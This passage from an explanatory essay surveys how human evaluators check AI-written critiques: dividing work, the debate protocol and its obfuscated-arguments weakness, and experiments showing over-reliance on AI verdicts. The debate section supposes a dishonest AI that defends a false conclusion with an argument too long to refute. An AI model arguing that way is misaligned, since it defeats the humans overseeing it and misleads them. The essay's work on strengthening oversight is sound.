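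The estimate of 0.43 is less dependable than the other two for mathematics. The studies within courses are more realistic, but they usually both mixed and spaced topics, so even the 0.24 may be only partly due to spacing. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) describes an older review that found a benefit in only a third of the studies of intellectual skills such as calculation, compared with over 80% of those of verbal information.

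The best length for the gap is also unclear. For mentally demanding tasks of average complexity, Donovan and Radosevich found a benefit of 0.77 from gaps of one to ten minutes but only 0.26 from gaps of more than a day. Cepeda and colleagues object that this review missed at least 55 relevant articles. In their own analysis of 317 experiments on verbal memory, the best gap between study sessions increased with the delay before the test. Spacing sessions days apart therefore makes most sense for material people need to remember for weeks, such as the practice cases that prepare evaluators to recognise a flaw.

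An evaluator judging a critique has much less to remember, because they can look at both the critique and the original work. An evaluator who remembered the drug critique perfectly the next morning still wouldn't know whether 200 patients really died before day 30.

A second session could also let the evaluator look up a source, ask a specialist or return to a hard step with more energy. They could end the first session by writing down a provisional verdict and the fact most likely to overturn it, then begin the second by checking that fact. For the drug study, the note might read, "Flaw looks real. Confirm that the 600 untreated patients include the early deaths." The note also saves the evaluator from reconstructing the whole argument.

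### Giving each person a small part

A team can divide a critique among several people instead of spreading it over several days. Factored cognition is the idea of dividing a hard question into small ones, which different people answer without seeing the whole question. Ought, a research non-profit, ran trials of it from about 2018. In one kind of trial, a programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes and then left notes for another programmer, who continued for ten more.

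A later trial, which Ought reported in 2020, was closer to verification. Participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews, but each saw only one step of an argument, without the review. Together they could expose some bad arguments by picking out implausible steps. But they often disagreed about whether a step was sound, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

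Dividing the work makes it easier to check each part more than once. In the earlier probability model, an evaluator with a 95% chance of following each of twenty steps had only about a 36% chance of following them all. If three such evaluators judge each step independently and the majority decides, the chance of getting all twenty right rises to about 86%. This takes sixty small judgements instead of twenty, and the gain will be smaller if all three evaluators misread the same confusing sentence.

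For the drug study, one person could find out when treatment began, and another could count the untreated patients who died before then. A third, given only their answers, could decide whether the early deaths explain the reported rates. None of them would have to connect more than a few facts.

The main objection to dividing an argument is that some flaws are visible only to someone who has the whole argument in mind. Each part may be sound even though the parts don't fit together, for example if a word changes meaning between steps 2 and 9. The delocalized defects in code review are of this kind. Whoever divides the argument also chooses the questions people answer. If an AI critic misreads the sound drug study and writes the questions itself, it may never ask when counting started in the study. Everyone could then answer their own question correctly and still support a false verdict.

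Seeing the whole work may help reviewers find smaller flaws too. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes an eye-tracking study in which reviewers who spent too little time reading through all the code before examining the details took longer to find defects. A later study found the same pattern.

A team can partly answer the objection by adding questions about how the parts relate, such as whether two steps use "treated" in the same sense. One person could also read the whole critique and rely on the others to check the details. But someone has to think of the right questions to add, and for an unfamiliar flaw that may be as hard as judging the whole argument.

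### Following one disputed branch

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, AI systems choose which part of an argument a person should examine. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which made the better case. When one system makes a claim, the other attacks the supporting point that seems weakest. They then argue about that point alone, and continue this way until they reach something the judge can check directly.

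This could greatly reduce how much the judge has to read. Suppose each claim rests on three others, through five levels, so that the full argument contains 363 supporting claims. If the debaters dispute one claim at each level, the judge reads only the three claims beneath each disputed one, or 15 in all.

In a debate about the drug study, one system might say that early deaths distort the results, and the other might reply that the study includes no early deaths. The judge would then have to look up only the number of untreated patients who died before day 30.

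The 2018 paper demonstrated the principle with handwritten digits. The judge, a computer program that saw only six pixels of each image, identified about 59% of the digits when the pixels were random and about 89% when two debaters chose them. However, the debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, whereas an AI critic can misdescribe a study.

A debate like this works only if the honest system can find the weak point. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way this can fail, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest system may support a false conclusion with a long argument in which neither side can find the mistake. The honest system may know that the conclusion is false, perhaps because another method gives a different answer, but can't say which step is wrong.

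Suppose the argument has 100 steps and only one is wrong. If the honest debater picks a step at random, there is a 99% chance that the judge will find it sound and side with the dishonest debater. If the judge instead rejected any long argument whenever the opponent insisted that it must contain a mistake somewhere, a dishonest debater could defeat a correct proof.

Researchers have proposed two main replies. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed forms of debate for questions someone could answer by following a procedure whose steps people can check. The honest debater carries out the procedure, so it has the correct result for every step and can show where a false account goes wrong. These forms of debate don't cover questions for which nobody has such a procedure.

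The same three researchers suggested a second method in 2025. One system breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The second system doesn't have to find the mistake, as long as its estimates are good enough that the first can't show them to be wrong. The researchers proved that this method works if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. A long argument in which every step must be true can be unstable. With 100 independent steps, the chance that all are true is about 90% if each has a 99.9% chance of being true, but about 37% if each has a 99% chance.

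Both replies are mathematical results that assume the judge answers the final question reliably. A person might not do so late in a long session, or when the last disputed step still requires relating six things at once.

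## Experiments with AI-assisted evaluators

Some researchers have tested whether help from an AI system leads people to better verdicts, with mixed results. Help that makes people more accurate when the AI is right often makes them less accurate when it is wrong, because they accept its answer without enough checking. This over-reliance is easy to confuse with overload, since either can lead someone reading a long explanation to a wrong verdict.

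### Critiques of summaries and code

In an early test, described in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI trained models to critique summaries of short stories, Wikipedia articles and other texts. Evaluators then looked for flaws in the summaries, some with eight critiques of each summary and others with no help. Those with critiques found 50% more flaws in AI-written summaries. Evaluators also checked summaries that people had deliberately written with an important but subtle flaw, and spotted it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without.

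Even with help, the evaluators missed more than half of the planted flaws. They may have overlooked the right critique among the eight, or none of the eight may have mentioned the flaw. OpenAI also found that its models were better at recognising flawed answers than at writing critiques of them, and that this gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. If a model detects a flaw but can't describe it, the evaluator has no critique to check, however much they can absorb.

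The task was also fairly easy. According to OpenAI, people understand such summaries well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate one. The company's announcement includes no measure of cognitive load or of how often a critique persuaded someone of a flaw that wasn't there.

False complaints matter more for CriticGPT, OpenAI's 2024 model for critiquing computer code. A critic that lists every possible bug will find more of the real ones but will also report more that don't exist. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, call this a trade-off between comprehensiveness and hallucination. They report that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

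The trade-off is more severe when the evaluator's time is limited. In an invented example, every program has one bug and an evaluator needs five minutes to check each complaint. One critic makes two complaints per program and includes the real bug 60% of the time, while another makes eight and includes it 90% of the time. In two hours, an evaluator who checks every complaint correctly can review 12 programs with the first critic and confirm about seven bugs, but only three programs with the second and confirm about three bugs. The longer list is still better for someone who has to get one particular program right.

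### Doing better by deferring

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and his colleagues had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. They did better than the model alone or people without it, and the researchers thought that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and suggest a simpler explanation. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

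A made-up example shows how well that strategy can work. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, for an average score of 55%, while the model gets 60% right regardless of which questions the person knows. If the person accepts the model's answer instead of guessing, they will average 76%, well above either alone, without evaluating any arguments. But with a model that is right 99% of the time, the same strategy gives 99.4%, only 0.4 percentage points more than the model alone.

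The transcripts are consistent with this explanation. Across 399 attempts at factual questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. One might expect the opposite if cross-examination had produced the good results. However, people probably ask more about questions they find hard, so the pattern doesn't show that longer conversations did any harm. The pattern also didn't appear with questions about long stories, which nobody could have answered from general knowledge.

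Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, so a participant who always accepted them would score 75%.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, describes the first experiment. The 192 participants, recruited online, each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and took a median of about seven minutes per question. Half of them read AI-written arguments for both answers before the chat. They averaged 73% accuracy and the others averaged 69%, but the difference was not significant overall, and neither group beat simple deference.

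In an exploratory analysis, however, people who had read both arguments did better on the questions the AI had got wrong. An evaluator is most useful on those questions, but each participant saw only one of them. In 72 conversations, a participant got the right answer after the AI had originally got it wrong. The AI came to support the right answer during 20 of these chats. In 40 others, participants caught the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining its replies. So some participants did evaluate what they read, though catching contradictions would fail against an AI whose mistakes were consistent.

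### Research that increased misplaced confidence

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that such answers were usually but not always correct, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half the participants also got six AI-written questions to guide their research. In one published example, the AI's answer is about 160 words long and the six questions add another 220, which more than doubles the reading.

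The guidance made no significant difference. People with it averaged 73% and people without it 74%. In the first of two waves of participants, those with guidance did significantly worse (72% compared with 74%), but not in the second, for which the researchers had changed the instructions and the pay.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have added cognitive load and led people to follow it mechanically, but they did not measure load. The guidance also had a more obvious weakness. Experts reviewed its questions for the twelve problems that the AI had got wrong, and judged only 39% of these questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Many of the questions would also have taken a long time to research properly.

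More worryingly, participants in both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. One participant who accepted a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

But an unbiased person might have reacted the same way. Suppose an evaluator is 75% sure that the AI is right. If the AI is wrong, their search has an 80% chance of revealing it, and if the AI is right, they will find nothing against it. After finding nothing, they should be about 94% sure. If the search had only a 20% chance of revealing a mistake, they should be about 79% sure. Some increase in confidence is reasonable in both cases, though it will be misplaced whenever the search misses a real mistake. Whether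 participants became too confident depends on how good they were at finding mistakes, which is hard to judge in an unfamiliar field.

Someone who looks for a mistake in a long critique and finds none should trust the critique much more if they would probably have noticed a mistake, but only slightly more if they could barely follow it.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested which parts of an AI's reasoning are worth showing to people. They recruited participants online for general competence, not skill at fact-checking, and had them check individual sentences from answers by Google's chatbot, Gemini. For each sentence, an AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether each claim was accurate, and gave an overall verdict with a confidence level.

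On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of several people.

The researchers then compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each, on these difficult sentences. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work. Participants spent a little over four minutes on each sentence. The table shows how often their verdicts matched the AI's in three of the groups.

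| What people saw | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 39% | 33 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 36% | 43 |
| Search results, quotations, explanation and verdict | 86% | About 55% | About 31 |

The 55% is an estimate based on the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. The third column also includes answers of "can't confidently assess", which the researchers counted as errors. People without help couldn't see the AI's verdict, so their matches with it only show how often they independently reached the same conclusion.

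Search results and quotations helped people distinguish the AI's correct verdicts from its mistakes. People who also saw the explanation and verdict agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and they distinguished the two about as well as people who had no help. Jain and colleagues therefore say that evidence alone leads to more appropriate trust.

The benefit to overall accuracy is less certain. People with search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for people without help (p = 0.023), the only significant improvement from any display. But the researchers tested nine displays, and even if none had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one p-value that low. People who saw evidence alone also weren't significantly more accurate overall than people who saw the full explanation and verdict. The evidence of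 over-reliance is stronger. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation and verdict did significantly worse than people without help (p < 0.001).

Jain and colleagues also combined AI and human judgement, using the AI's verdict where it was confident and otherwise a majority vote of people who were given search results and quotations. The combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the people with help took part later and could have been in the earlier experiments.

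Practice seems to have helped. In a later round, people without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. On the difficult sentences, seeing evidence no longer improved accuracy, and seeing the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence reduced it. This resembles the expertise reversal effect, but unnecessary mental work need not be the cause. The AI was right on only about 60% of these sentences, so the better people become at judging for themselves, the more accuracy they lose by following it.

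### Too much text or too much trust

Overload could explain why the explanation and verdict did harm. They gave people more to read, and someone who couldn't take it all in might have relied on the verdict. Participants rated their own confidence and the helpfulness of the assistance, but neither rating measures load.

Comparing the displays gives some indirect evidence. One display showed only the verdict and the AI's confidence, hardly enough text to overload anyone, yet it also made people significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. The longest display, with twice as much text as any other, contained two full fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts. It did no significant harm when the AI was wrong, but it didn't help when the AI was right either. Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored it.

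The harm therefore seems to have depended more on whether people saw a single verdict than on how much they had to read. An exception is that the verdict alone, without a confidence level, did no significant harm.

The researchers also offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, which did not reduce over-reliance. This is evidence against laziness as the main cause, but it doesn't distinguish trust from overload, because a bonus doesn't increase people's working memory or give them a reason to doubt an AI they believe.

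The two causes can also combine. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that cognitive load makes people more likely to accept an automated system's output. An evaluator might start to check a critique, lose track at the fifth step and accept the conclusion because the AI is usually right.

To separate the causes, researchers could vary the length of an explanation independently of whether it includes a verdict. They could also measure cognitive load with the tone task described earlier and ask people about the argument afterwards.

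| Test | Expected result if overload is the cause | Expected result if over-reliance is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the explanation but keep the verdict | Fewer mistakes | Little change |
| Keep the explanation but hide the verdict | Little change | Fewer mistakes when the AI is wrong |
| Time responses to the tones | Slower during long or difficult explanations | Little slowing if people only skim |
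| Ask about the argument | Poor answers despite careful reading | Good answers without checking, or poor answers after skimming |

No single measurement would be enough. For example, someone who answers questions about the argument poorly could have been overloaded or could have barely read it. Reading times would help tell these cases apart.

### Physicians who review long notes

Reading a paragraph about a single sentence is much less work than reading a long technical document. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) studied experts with more to read. A Google AI system interviewed actors playing patients in 60 text-based consultations. After each one, it wrote a note with the patient's symptoms, a diagnosis and its justification, a treatment plan and a draft message to the patient. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians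 and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job.

Twenty more experienced physicians, with a median of 12 years in practice, reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them. They could edit any part before deciding whether to send the message. The full conversation appeared beside the note so they could compare the two.

The AI's notes were much longer than people's notes and took slightly longer to review. Reviewing them still took about 40% less time than physicians had needed for a whole text consultation in an earlier study.

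In interviews, the physicians said that reviewing and editing took a lot of effort. Vedadi and colleagues hypothesize that the longer notes may have increased cognitive load, and they call for better measurement. Seven of the physicians filled in a version of the NASA Task Load Index, a common workload questionnaire. But they did so after the study, about the reviewing task in general, and they hadn't known which notes came from the AI. Their answers therefore can't show that the AI's notes were more demanding. The extra time can't show this either, because a longer note takes longer to read even if every sentence is easy.

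The physicians often shortened the AI's notes, for example by deleting its justification of the diagnosis. That fits the expertise reversal effect, but a justification can also contain a mistake that shows the diagnosis is wrong. In one case, the AI missed a patient's upper right abdominal pain and so argued that an inflamed gallbladder was unlikely.

The physicians rarely improved the AI's diagnoses. Independent physicians rated the notes before and after editing, and found that the edits improved diagnostic quality in about 7% of scenarios and reduced it in about 22%. Edits to the early-career physicians' notes improved it in 20%. Overload might be part of the reason, but the AI's notes also left less to improve. An automated assessment found the AI's leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians. Vedadi and colleagues found no significant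 correlation between the length of notes and their ratings.

The physicians didn't know which notes the AI had written, so special trust in AI can't explain the results either. They approved the message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases for both the AI and the group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

The reviewing physicians did better at the narrower task of checking notes against the conversation. All the note writers, human and AI, sometimes included details that didn't match it, and the researchers concluded from examples that the physicians consistently corrected these. Comparing a statement with the source beside it is much like checking whether a critique describes a study accurately. Deciding on the best diagnosis requires weighing many facts, and experts may disagree about the answer even when none of them is overloaded.

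### The missing experiment

None of these experiments, nor the earlier studies by Friedman and Zhou and their colleagues, varied only the length of a flaw's explanation. Jain and colleagues' longer displays, for example, also contained different kinds of information. To find out how much of a critique people can absorb, researchers would need to explain the same real and false flaws at several lengths.

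The two drug studies could serve as a model for the materials. Researchers could write 24 critiques and pair each with two pieces of work, one that has the alleged flaw and one that doesn't. They could then write four versions of each critique:

- about 30 words, with only the allegation and the decisive fact
- about 70 words, with the main steps
- about 300 words, with every calculation and a reference to the source of each fact
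- about 300 words, with the main steps and a general discussion of the error

The last two would show whether any effect came from the length or from the content of the extra words. Another version, several pages long, would be closer to the critiques evaluators may face in practice.

Each evaluator would judge 24 cases, six at each length, and see each critique only once, with either the flawed or the sound work. Detecting an effect on novices of the size in the drug-study example would then take at least 200 novices, based on the earlier estimate of 1,200 verdicts per version. The true number would be higher because verdicts from the same person tend to resemble each other. Researchers would also need a separate group of specialists to find out whether the best length depends on knowledge. They could measure what each person knew with a test several days earlier, covering many kinds of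 error.

During the session, researchers would record reading time, responses to occasional tones and whether the evaluator opened the original work. After each verdict, the evaluator would rate their mental effort and name the fact that decided it. Someone who accepts the critique of the flawed drug study but can't say how many untreated patients there were may have reached the right verdict only by trusting the critique.

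The experiment has to report acceptance rates for real and false flaws separately. Suppose evaluators accept 70% of real flaws and 30% of false ones after reading short critiques, but 85% and 45% after reading long ones. They are right 70% of the time in both cases, so the longer critiques have only made them more trusting. If they instead accepted 85% of real flaws and 15% of false ones, the extra detail would have helped them tell real flaws from false ones. Overload would probably bring the two acceptance rates closer together, for example to 60% and 40%, and slow responses to the tones.

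Running this experiment on the most difficult work would be harder, because researchers can't score a verdict unless they know whether the flaw is real. Jain and colleagues expect it to become harder to collect reliable answers from experts as AI systems improve. Researchers could instead plant flaws in work that specialists have already checked, although planted flaws may be easier to explain than the ones an AI system makes on its own.
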